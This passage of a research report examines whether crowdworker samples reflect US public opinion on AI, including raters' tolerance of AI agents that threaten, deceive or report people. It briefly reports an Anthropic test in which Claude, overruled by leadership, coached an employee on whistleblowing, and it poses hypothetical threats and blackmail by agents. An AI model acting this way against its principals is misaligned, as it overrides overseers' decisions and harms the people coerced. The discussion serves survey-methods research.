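Prolific respondents scored lower than Ipsos respondents on all six of the survey's main indices, including moral concern for AI, perceived threat from AI, and how far people think AI has a mind. Perhaps people who use AI a lot are more inclined to see it as ordinary software. Enthusiasm for AI alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because it would tend to go with more moral concern as well as less fear. In the Prolific sample, 11% believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 17% of the Ipsos sample, although more of the Prolific sample thought it possible (41% against 35%).

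In 2024, 57% of the Prolific sample and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Earlier rounds used market research panels, as the Ipsos sample did, and found 58% support in 2021 and 62% in 2023. Switching to Prolific in 2024 would therefore have made support appear to fall, although it rose in the panel samples.

### How big are the differences?

With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 percentage points is enough to be statistically significant. The 82% figure therefore shows that differences were widespread, but many could be small. The 9-point gap on the ban has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, and a majority of each sample supported the ban.

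The regression results suggest that the gap in moral concern was about 0.45 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen Ipsos respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other sample about 62% of the time. The gaps on the other five indices were between about 0.14 and 0.22 standard deviations. For perceived threat, the Ipsos respondent would score higher only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected if there were no gap.

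### Do the samples' traits explain the gap?

Pauketat and colleagues used a method called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to test whether the samples' different makeup accounted for their different answers. The method splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured traits predict and a remainder:

gap = sum over traits of (difference in the trait's average × effect of the trait) + remainder

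The effect of a trait is how much the answer changes, on average, when that trait rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The remainder covers everything else, including traits the survey didn't measure and traits that go with different answers in the two samples.

On moral concern, the Ipsos sample averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51, a gap of 0.43. Measured traits explained 4.3% of this gap, or about 0.02 points. The method therefore predicts that Prolific respondents would still have scored about 0.41 points lower if the two samples had been alike on every measured trait.

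The results also give each trait's share of the gap, and some shares are negative, which means that making the samples equal on that trait would widen the gap. For example, exposure to AI, meaning how often people read or watch material about it, contributed −9.1% of the gap in moral concern. Exposure averaged 1.43 in the Ipsos sample and 1.90 in the Prolific sample, a difference of −0.47. The published share implies that moral concern rose by about 0.08 points with each unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives −0.04, which is about −9% of the 0.43-point gap. The difference in exposure alone would therefore have made Prolific respondents slightly *more* concerned than the Ipsos sample.

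| | Gap (Ipsos minus Prolific) | Explained by measured traits | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concern | 0.43 | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| Caution about sentient AI | 0.31 | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| Perceived threat | 0.25 | −40.1% | 140.1% |
| Belief that AI has a mind | 4.99 | −44.4% | 144.4% |

The unexplained remainder exceeds 100% of the gap when the explained share is negative. Based on their traits, Prolific respondents should have scored about 2.2 points higher than the Ipsos sample on belief that AI has a mind. They scored 5 points lower, which leaves 7.2 points unexplained. The percentages can also be large because the gap itself is small. On how people should treat sentient AI, the explained share was −120.1%, but that is only 0.23 points.

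People who had read and watched more about AI felt less threatened by it, while those with more direct experience, such as having talked to an AI, felt more threatened. Exposure to material about AI explained 39.4% of the lower perceived threat among Prolific participants, and direct experience contributed −60.0%. Adjusting for a single measure of "AI experience" could therefore move the estimate in either direction.

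Measured traits explained much less of the difference between the two groups here than in the 2013 MTurk survey, perhaps because political parties have no settled positions on the moral status of machines. The large unexplained remainder could come from who joins Prolific or from how the two groups answer surveys.

### Is the Ipsos sample a good guide to the public?

Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample nationally representative, but it came from commercial panels that people volunteer to join, not from Ipsos's probability panel, KnowledgePanel. The comparison therefore shows that two opt-in sources disagree, and some of the error may be in the Ipsos sample. A staff researcher at Prolific responded to the findings, and the discussion moved on to other biases that different online samples may have. This argument is fair, although Prolific has a commercial interest in it.

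Opt-in panels measure rare beliefs particularly badly. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center put the question to its probability panel, 3% agreed. Careless or insincere answers could also have inflated Ipsos's figure of 17% for belief that sentient AI exists, in which case Prolific's 11% may be closer to the truth.

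However, random answering is a poor explanation for the gap on the ban, because it would have pulled the Ipsos figure towards 50%, and that figure was further from 50% than Prolific's. Respondents who tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes could still have raised the Ipsos figure.

The Ipsos sample was clearly closer than the Prolific sample to the US public in experience with AI, though the survey questions were worded differently. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults had used an AI chatbot in the summer of 2024. A few months later, 29% of the Ipsos sample and 64% of the Prolific sample reported having had a conversation with a robot or AI. Stagnaro and colleagues' nine-sample study also found that two market research panels were closer than Prolific to the public in political attitudes.

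The Ipsos figures are therefore probably the better estimates of public opinion, though they are far from certain. *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey* (2024) found that opt-in and probability samples gave different results on internet access, and suggests that surveys of attitudes to technology recruit at least some people by probability methods.

Researchers nonetheless treat Prolific's quota sample as representative of the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for instance, surveyed 825 Prolific users and describes them as a representative sample of the US public. The sample was matched to the population on political affiliation as well as sex, age and ethnicity, which should reduce its liberal lean. But politics explained less than 2% of the gap in moral concern between the Prolific and Ipsos samples, so the political quota may do little to make opinions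 about whether AI can have experiences more representative.

### Other comparisons

The clearest comparison with a probability sample comes from *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Participants in its public consultation answered a question that Pew had asked Americans the same year, and said whether they supported a policy on how AI should handle medical advice.

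| View of AI | Pew, 2023 | Participants | Participants with this view who backed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

The participants were three times as likely as the public to be mainly excited about AI, and those who were excited were much more likely to back the policy. Overall support was 0.31 × 87 + 0.43 × 78 + 0.26 × 54, or about 75%. Reweighting the participants to match Pew's shares for each view of AI, rescaled to add up to 100%, lowers support to about 66%. The paper estimates that true support could be as much as 10 points lower than measured. Both estimates assume that excitement about AI is the only difference that needs correcting. Even so, the results are direct evidence that general optimism about AI can inflate approval of a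 particular use of it.

Crowdworkers came closer to the public in Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues' *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022). The study gave the same questions to 743 Americans matched to the census by the survey firm Qualtrics, 755 workers from the platform Clickworker, and 175 AI practitioners. When asked to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems, both the census-matched sample and the crowdworkers most often chose safety, privacy and performance. AI practitioners chose fairness more often.

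Crowdworkers rated accountability, fairness, transparency and autonomy slightly lower than the census-matched sample did, even after controls for demographics and politics. The differences were 0.03 to 0.06 points, on ratings that were typically around 0.8. The two samples also differed on whether to prioritise performance or fairness, but the direction is unclear. According to the paper's text, crowdworkers favoured performance less often, but in its regression they favoured it more.

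Jakesch and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers could provide useful input on values. That seems right for broad priorities, but people can almost all agree that safety is important and still disagree about what an AI may do to achieve it. Attention checks removed 31% of the census-matched sample and 20% of the crowdworkers. This left many of the less careful members of the public out of the final comparison, which may also have made the samples more alike.

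*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) found a similar pattern when it repeated an MTurk study with 164 people whom Qualtrics recruited to match the US on gender, age and region. The two samples ranked possible rights for AI and robots in a similar order, although support for individual rights differed somewhat. A sample of 164 has a margin of error of about 8 points on any one percentage, so the study could easily miss a gap like the one on banning sentient AI.

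Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, describe earlier research on online privacy and security in which MTurk answers were generally representative of people under 50 or with some college education. If that also holds for AI, a crowd sample is most likely to miss the views of older and less educated people.

### What probability samples show

Americans have become more worried about AI. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%.

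Roser compared five probability surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in all of them. One dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. The size of the negative majority depends heavily on the question, as results from Pew, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* show:

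| Survey in 2026 | Question | Negative | Positive | Both or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| The Pulse of NH, October | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | Not reported |

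The positive share ranges from 9% to 42%, mostly because some questions offer a middle answer and others don't. That 33-point range is much larger than the 9-point gap between Prolific and Ipsos on the ban, so question wording can easily matter more than who answers.

The estimates are closer together on whether AI is moving too fast. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought so in February 2026, and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found 64%. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found 71% in a May poll. The surveys also differed in wording and date, so recruitment alone may not explain YouGov's higher figure.

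The public also wants limits on AI. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% autonomous AI agents doing harm. These are general attitudes, and someone who wants AI under human control might still accept a particular act by an agent, such as a threat that stops a fraud.

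The error caused by a pool's makeup changes as public opinion changes. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those 65 and over, so a young crowd sample would have understated public concern. By 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%, so adjusting for age would correct little. The effect of a sample's political lean may even have reversed. In the 2024 comparison, the Prolific sample's liberal lean was associated with slightly lower perceived threat. By June 2026, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, so the same lean could now make a pool look more worried than the country.

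## Do experimental effects found with crowdworkers hold in the wider population?

Average effects found with crowdworkers usually hold in the wider population. Researchers have repeated dozens of survey experiments on both crowdworkers and national samples of Americans, and the average effects mostly match. Crowd samples are much less reliable for identifying which groups react more strongly, and some questions about AI depend on those differences.

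### Why an effect can carry over when an opinion doesn't

In a survey experiment, chance decides which version of a question or story each person sees. The people who see one version should therefore have about the same mix of ages, politics and attitudes as those who see the other, so the gap between their average answers estimates the effect of changing the version. In any sample, that average effect is a weighted sum:

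average effect = sum over groups of (group's share of the sample × effect in that group)

A sample's makeup affects the average effect only when groups react differently. If the effect is the same size in every group, changing each group's share of the sample doesn't change the average, because the shares always add up to 1.

Suppose an AI agent tries to make a factory cut its pollution, either by reporting the factory to the regulator or by threatening its owner. The approval figures below are invented, but the proportions of liberals, 30% of the public and 60% of the crowd pool, are close to those in the ANES and MTurk samples in the 2013 comparison.

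| | Liberals | Everyone else | Public | Crowd pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the report | 80% | 60% | 66% | 72% |
| **If both groups react alike:** approve of the threat | 50% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| Overreach penalty | 30 points | 30 points | **30 points** | **30 points** |
| **If liberals are more forgiving:** approve of the threat | 60% | 20% | 32% | 44% |
| Overreach penalty | 20 points | 40 points | **34 points** | **28 points** |

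When both groups react alike, the pool rates each act 6 points too favourably but estimates the penalty correctly. When liberals are more forgiving, perhaps because they care more about the pollution, the pool understates the penalty by 6 points. As with levels of opinion, the error is the gap in the liberal share (30 percentage points) multiplied by the gap between the groups' penalties (20 points).

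### How well average effects replicate

*The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) compared the results of 20 experiments on MTurk with results from a population-based sample. Many of the effects were similar, and the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.75.

Such a match could arise because people react much alike, or because their reactions differ in ways unrelated to who joins MTurk. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, used 27 experiments to try to distinguish these explanations. The original samples came mostly from the probability panel KnowledgePanel, and the repeats used MTurk. For each experiment, they estimated the effect separately in up to 16 groups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60.

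Across 393 comparisons of an experiment's effect on the same group in the two samples, the estimates differed significantly in 59 (15%). Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of these differences are probably real. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions.

Coppock and colleagues also fitted a line for each group across the experiments, where a slope of 1 would mean that the original and MTurk effects matched. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for liberals to 1.01 for moderates, with 0.75 for conservatives, 0.86 for Republicans and 0.88 for Democrats. A slope below 1 suggests that MTurk workers reacted more strongly than people from the same group in the original samples, though most of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slope of 1.

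Within a single experiment, the groups that reacted most strongly in the original sample were usually not the ones that reacted most strongly on MTurk. Coppock and colleagues attribute this to the lack of real differences between groups, since most groups' effects were so close to the average that their order was largely noise. They conclude that average effects match between the two samples because people react in similar ways.

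This is a convincing explanation for the 27 experiments. But it also implies that they contained few large group differences, so they are a weak test of whether MTurk would reveal one where it exists. Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small, and expect bigger samples to show different patterns on MTurk, though not large ones.

There is also less evidence than the paper's total of 101,745 survey responses suggests. A later list of corrections, *Errata*, says this figure counts some survey waves several times and that the analyses used 69,599 observations. The correction changes none of the estimates, but several experiments shared the same MTurk respondents, so the 27 tests are not fully separate.

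Results on Lucid were similar. *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results* (Coppock and McClellan, 2019) repeated five experiments there with about 3,500 people. Four matched the earlier findings well. The exception tested ways of correcting the rumour that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health law, would set up "death panels". Coppock and McClellan suggest that Lucid's respondents may have changed over time in ways that demographic quotas don't control.

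They also argue that matching the national average often doesn't matter. A theory about all adults should hold for adults on Lucid too, so an experiment there is a fair test of it. This argument is reasonable for a theory about how people think, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how much public approval an AI would lose by making a threat, because that depends on the size of the effect in one particular population.

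Workers might also exaggerate an effect because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Coppock and McClellan cite experiments in which researchers made their preferred answer obvious and found little or no change in responses. Such guesses are therefore less likely to distort an overreach penalty, although those experiments were not designed to put anyone's pay at risk.

### Are panel members too eager as well?

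A crowd sample and a probability panel could agree because both contain too many people who like answering surveys. The research organisation NORC recruits its panel in a way that allows a partial check of this. About 6% of the people it approaches join after the first invitation. NORC then picks some of the rest at random, offers them more money and visits their homes, and about 28% of this group join.

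Across 50 experiments on this panel between 2017 and 2020, effects were nearly identical on average among reluctant and eager recruits, with a slope of 1.05. The effects differed detectably between the two groups in only four experiments, where chance alone would produce two or three. This is good evidence that eagerness to take surveys rarely changes an average effect, though the panel leaves out people who refuse even after a visit.

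### Experiments that came out differently

Some effects do depend on the sample, usually for reasons that are easy to see. In one experiment, Americans became more opposed to abortion if they first had to consider God's view of it. Mullinix and colleagues did not find this effect on MTurk, where many workers are atheists.

In *Online panels in social science research* (2019), Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues repeated the experiment with 446 MTurk workers and 534 people from Prime Panels, all of whom had passed a short vocabulary test. Thinking about God first raised opposition by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the Prime Panels sample, but by a negligible 0.06 on MTurk. Only 59% of the MTurk workers believed in God, compared with 80% of the Prime Panels sample.

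Experience with a scenario can also change an effect. Chandler and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Some read a version in which they would divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, and others read a version in which they would have to push a bystander in front of it.

| Sample | Would divert | Would push | Difference |
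|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Panels | 89.3% | 31.4% | 57.9 points |
| MTurk | 78.2% | 30.5% | 47.7 points |
| MTurk workers new to the dilemma | 85.5% | 34.4% | 51.1 points |

Almost the same share of each sample would push the bystander, but the method made more difference in one sample than in the other. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which samples show similar experimental effects but differ in their average answers. About 61% of the MTurk workers had seen the dilemma before, compared with 11% of the Prime Panels respondents. Without the experienced workers, the MTurk sample no longer differed detectably from the Prime Panels sample, although only 173 workers remained.

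Adjusting for age, education, marital status and race did not remove the difference between the full samples. Workers who have rated many stories about AI agents making threats could likewise react less to the next one, and their demographic data would not show this.

*Beyond reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2025) tested this kind of adjustment on a much larger scale, using 680 repeats of 25 psychology experiments, including ten about moral judgment, from 65 research sites. For each pair of sites, the researchers used the result at one to predict a range for the result at the other, after adjusting for traits such as age, sex, education, income and political ideology. The ranges should have contained the true result 95% of the time but did so less often. People at different sites therefore reacted differently for reasons the measured traits did not capture.

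These sites were in several countries, so they probably varied more than two American samples would. Jin and colleagues also found that the unmeasured differences were often smaller than the measured ones. So if a pool looks very different from the public, that is a reason to suspect that the effects found in it may differ too.

### Two experiments in nine samples

The nine-sample study included two well-known experiments. The detailed results again come from the summary of *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* on Fabio Giglietto's website.

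One experiment varied the wording of a question about government spending. Americans are more willing to support "assistance to the poor" than "welfare", and all nine samples showed this effect. The other experiment asked people to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disease outbreak. People tend to prefer the safe option when the question describes lives saved and the risky one when it describes lives lost, even though the outcomes are the same. This effect also appeared in every sample and did not vary with demographics.

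The welfare wording affected some groups more than others, depending on party, race and age, but these differences appeared only in the more representative samples. A researcher who ran the experiment on one of the other platforms would have found that the wording matters, but would have wrongly concluded that it affects Democrats and Republicans about equally.

Weighting did not recover the missing differences, although weighted samples gave the right main effects even on open MTurk. As with opinions, weighting can't correct for which Republicans signed up, so it won't help if those who did react differently from other Republicans.

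Careless answers shrink effects, so they could explain part of the age difference if young people on their phones answer carelessly more often. But the least careful samples included both the representative Lucid sample and the unrepresentative open MTurk sample, so carelessness alone doesn't explain why the group differences appeared in some samples and not others.

### Correlations in crowd samples

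Crowd samples are also less reliable for measuring how traits are related, such as whether conservatives are more likely to support the death penalty. Thompson and Pickett (2019), in *Are Relational Inferences from Crowdsourced and Opt-in Samples Generalizable?*, compared four MTurk samples and one from SurveyMonkey's opt-in panel with the 2016 General Social Survey (GSS), which interviews a national probability sample. They used regression to estimate how demographics and attitudes related to four opinions about crime and policing.

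The relationships usually ran in the same direction online as in the GSS, but their sizes often differed, and 54% of the online estimates fell outside the 95% confidence interval of the corresponding GSS estimate. Chance would have put only about 17% outside if both sources had measured the same relationships equally precisely. Neither weighting on demographics nor controlling for them was enough to correct the differences.

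The levels of opinion measured on MTurk were unreliable too. For example, 68% of people in the GSS could imagine a situation in which they would approve of a police officer striking a man. The figure was the same in one MTurk sample but 77% in another a year later.

The way people come to join a platform can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose liberals join whatever they think of technology, while conservatives join mostly if they are keen on it. The platform's conservatives will then be keener on technology than conservatives in general. A researcher might find that they tolerate more from an AI than the platform's liberals do, even if liberals and conservatives nationally have identical views. Controlling for age and education wouldn't remove the distortion, because it comes from enthusiasm for technology.

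As Thompson and Pickett explain, experiments avoid this problem because people join before they are randomly assigned a version, so joining can't create a link between the version they see and what they already think. The average effect may still fail to generalise, but only if people who join react differently from people who don't.

### When the AI shares the rater's goal

People may be more forgiving of an AI that oversteps for a cause they support. A researcher could test this by comparing the overreach penalty between people who share the AI's goal and people who oppose it. For a political goal, that largely means comparing Democrats with Republicans.

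Researchers can randomly assign Republicans to read about a report or a threat, but they can't randomise which Republicans join Prolific. The experiment measures each party's penalty, but the difference between the parties also depends on who signed up. A crowd sample could therefore give an accurate average penalty and still give a misleading answer about shared goals.

The researcher can improve the design by randomising the goal too, so that people in each party read about causes they support and causes they oppose. This allows Republicans to be compared with other Republicans in the sample. But if the Republicans on the platform are less committed to their party than most Republicans, the study will still understate how much a shared goal matters.

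A further difficulty is that a sample of crowdworkers may include too few Republicans to compare the parties precisely. If a study of 1,000 workers had the same party shares as the 2013 MTurk sample, it would include about 146 Republicans, or 73 for each version of the story. The margin of error on the difference between the two parties' penalties could then be as large as 19 points, so the study could easily miss a real 10-point difference. Setting quotas for party would reduce the margin of error.

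*A political spectrograph*, a 2026 study of political opinion, found that a speaker's identity biased strong Republicans more than other respondents on Prolific. This difference did not appear in a pilot with 166 MTurk workers and 130 volunteers. The researchers suggest that Prolific's respondents were less used to such studies, but the pilot was also small and heavily liberal, so it may have included too few strong Republicans to show the difference.

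## Does raters' tolerance of coercive AI reflect public opinion?

No published study appears to have put the same scenarios of AI threats, blackmail, deception or unauthorised reporting to both crowdworkers and a sample of the general public. Any answer rests on studies of related behaviour, parallels from politics, and known differences between the two groups. These suggest that when crowdworkers firmly reject open coercion by an AI, the public probably does too, but the share of crowdworkers who tolerate it is not a reliable estimate of the share of the public who do. For milder overreach, such as reporting a crime without permission, crowdworkers could be more or less tolerant than the public.

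Developers already face this kind of behaviour in tests. Anthropic has published simulations in which AI agents took unauthorised action, and calls the results early warning signs, not real incidents. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes one in which the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Anthropic's model Claude alerted the leadership, but a fictional version of the chief executive rejected the concerns after reviewing the evidence. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic classed this as clearly misaligned. Many people might admire it, but no survey seems to have measured whether they do.

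### Machines that lie, threaten or use force

The closest thing to a test of the overreach penalty is a study of cleaning robots. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) asked people to imagine that they were in a robot's way. The robot was always trying to get them to move so that it could clean, but its methods ranged from polite requests and explanations to commands and threats. Participants found the negative methods less acceptable, less trustworthy and more frightening than the others. In the version set at a train station, they were also less willing to move when the robot used these methods.

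These results are weak evidence about coercion itself. Babel and colleagues grouped the methods by how unpleasant participants had rated them, which partly explains why the "negative" group was less accepted. In the station study, that group even included a robot pleading for sympathy. The samples were also small and resembled neither a crowdworker pool nor the public. The station study had 61 participants, 89% of them students, and the other study, set in a kitchen, had 93.

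People may judge coercion by a machine more harshly than coercion by a person. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes earlier research in which people accepted a human nurse forcing a patient to take medication, but not a robot doing so in the same circumstances with the same result. Yet they accepted either nurse disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. People may therefore object to a machine that coerces someone but be fairly tolerant of one that exceeds its orders to protect someone's freedom. *Ethics 4.0* adapted the scenario but left out the forced medication, so it can't confirm the finding about coercion.

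A larger study, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), examined deception. It randomly assigned 498 Prolific participants to read one of three stories. Participants rated their approval of the robot's behaviour from −100 to +100 and its deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

| What the robot did | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
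| Told a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her dead husband would be home soon | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Complained of soreness and low pay while carrying a couch with a co-worker | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secretly filmed a guest while cleaning a holiday rental | −74.6 | 78.3 |

The first two stories seemed about equally deceptive, but approval differed by 62 points. Many participants justified the lie to the woman as a way to prevent harm or spare her feelings, so a kind purpose can evidently make a machine's deception acceptable. Because the stories also differed in their victims and settings, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of purpose.

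Raters' approval of the kind lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so a modest change in who takes part could noticeably move the average. Raters may also disapprove of someone other than the machine. About 80% of those who read about the secret filming thought another party had been deceptive too, usually the property's owner or manager.

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of behaviour. Its 589 American participants came from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and political affiliation. Each rated 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The lowest average, 1.31, was for letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Letting it make such decisions about conventional weapons averaged 1.34, and criminal sentencing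 without human review averaged 1.85.

Some of the 100 items describe people deceiving or forcing an AI, but none describes an AI threatening, blackmailing or reporting a person on its own initiative. The weapons items do allow a rough comparison with the public. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 US adults by a technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The questions differ, but raters and the public both clearly object to giving an AI this power, and a rater pool's liberal lean has little effect on a view that both parties share.

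Eriksson and colleagues also asked whether each item was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. The shares of people who ticked each quality predicted 91% of the variation in average acceptability between items, compared with 70% for risk and benefit alone. Among uses of AI by organisations, those that seemed dishonest or unnatural were much less acceptable, while seeming beneficial had no statistically reliable effect once the other qualities were taken into account. If the same holds for coercion, the benefit of stopping a fraud may do little to make an AI's blackmail of an executive more acceptable.

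But raters don't always recognise the violation a researcher had in mind. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior (2025)*, a study of about 28 people, included a scenario in which an AI reveals after many years that it has been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. The researchers meant this as a betrayal, but 15 participants had mixed feelings, six thought it was good behaviour, and none described it as disloyal. Some thought the user should have expected it.

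### Reporting people to the authorities

"Reporting" covers several different acts. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, distinguish an AI that exposes wrongdoing by the organisation that made it from one that discloses what a user did in private. They call only the first "whistleblowing", and propose that the AI should normally try an internal compliance channel first and go to an outside auditor or regulator if the matter is urgent or the internal channel fails. Most people would probably see a difference between an AI that emails a company's compliance team and one that calls the police about its user.

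Surveys of the public haven't been this detailed. The closest ones ask what companies should do, not what an AI may decide for itself. Two of them, *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* and *Roughly three-quarters say online services should report lawbreakers to the government*, come from the polling firm Verasight, which finds respondents through random addresses, random text messages and targeted online recruitment, a mix of probability and opt-in methods. The third, Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), questioned 4,005 members of a Canadian online panel. It followed a mass shooting in British Columbia by a suspect whom OpenAI had banned seven months earlier without alerting the authorities.

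| Survey | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, September 2023 | Online services should monitor people's behaviour and report crime to law enforcement | 51% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Online services should report people who break laws to the government | 73% |
| Angus Reid Institute, March 2026 | AI companies should have to report chatbot users even if the activity is only potentially illegal | 32% |
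| Angus Reid Institute, March 2026 | AI companies should have to report chatbot users, but only if the activity is illegal | 45% |

Support differs by 22 points between the two Verasight results, though they are only four months apart. This is most likely because agreeing with the first statement meant accepting monitoring as well as reporting. Similar differences in wording could easily change whether a majority seems to approve of an AI agent reporting its user, so none of these figures can serve as a benchmark for ratings of AI agents.

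In Canada, 77% of respondents chose one of the two answers favouring some duty to report, while 9% opposed any such duty. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report* (El Shennawy, 2026) found that readers of a business news site also strongly favoured reporting suspected violence, but they were subscribers who chose to respond.

The Canadian results also vary sharply with age. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17% of men and 25% of women wanted companies to report activity that was only potentially illegal, compared with 43% and 46% among those aged 55 and over. For men and women combined, support was about 21% in the youngest group, 25% among people aged 35 to 54 and 45% in the oldest group. A pool with 60% of its raters in the youngest group, 30% in the middle and 10% in the oldest would put support at about 25% instead of 32%, making the public look less tolerant of reporting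 on this question than it is.

People may be more comfortable with an AI that enforces a rule than with one that makes a moral decision. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of roles in which an AI upholds standards set by others, such as checking a supply chain for forced labour. Participants rated AI more favourably than humans in these roles because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives. This is some reason to expect support for an AI that reports a breach under its employer's policy, but it is a much weaker guide to how people would react to an AI that decides for itself that a crime justifies breaking a confidence.

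Condemning an act in an opinion survey costs nothing, a weakness that experiments with real money avoid. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), people instructed either a human or an AI on how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls. Inaccurate reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people saw the instructions and could pay to flag them, which cancelled the instructor's gain in favour of the charity.

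These observers flagged more often when the instructions were more unethical, but whether the instructions were for a human or an AI made no difference. They were willing to pay to stop misuse of an AI. But they were judging the person who gave the orders, and might react differently to an AI that misbehaves on its own. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) write in *Till I can get my satisfaction* that there is little research on the public's desire to punish AI itself. In one set of studies they review, participants wanted to punish an AI for causing harm, though they doubted that punishing it would work as retribution or deterrence.

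### When raters share the AI's cause

Political research offers a parallel to the idea that people forgive bad means used for a cause they support. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) had roughly 1,700 American voters choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Such a position lowered a candidate's support by about 12 points on average. But voters were more forgiving of their own party's candidates, and few would switch parties to punish one.

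Raters could treat an AI the same way, excusing its threats against a company they dislike. But the effect may well be weaker than in elections, because voters who abandon their own candidate help elect someone whose policies they oppose, while raters who condemn an AI's threat give up nothing and can still support its cause.

The liberal lean of crowdworkers can therefore make a pool overstate or understate the public's tolerance of coercion, depending on whom the AI threatens. Liberals might be more tolerant than everyone else when it threatens a polluter, and less tolerant when it threatens an abortion clinic. If the difference is 10 points, having as many extra liberals as MTurk had in 2013 shifts the pool's figure by about 3 points.

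If a study includes equal numbers of liberal and conservative causes, these errors could roughly cancel in the overall average, although the figure for each story would still be off. Researchers who just pick causes they consider good may end up with an unbalanced set. The lean should matter less for causes that both parties support, such as stopping a fraud. It might still have some effect if liberals object more to harsh methods in general, as MTurk workers' lower support for the death penalty hints.

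### How careless answers inflate rare approval

Some people in any survey click without reading. Let t be the true share who tolerate an act, c the share of respondents who answer carelessly, and g the share of those careless respondents who happen to choose "acceptable". If careless people have the same real views as everyone else, the survey will show

observed = (1 − c)t + cg

Suppose 3% of people would really accept a threat by an AI, 10% of respondents are careless, and half of those pick "acceptable". The survey will show 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7% acceptance. Careless clicks account for 5 of those 7.7 points, so about two-thirds of the apparent supporters have expressed no view.

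Subtracting t from both sides gives the error, c(g − t). Careless answers pull the result towards g, and have the most effect on views that are very rare or nearly universal. With 10% careless respondents who approve half the time:

| True tolerance | Tolerance in the survey | Survey figure ÷ true figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 5.9 |
| 3% | 7.7% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 14.0% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
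| 50% | 50.0% | 1.0 |

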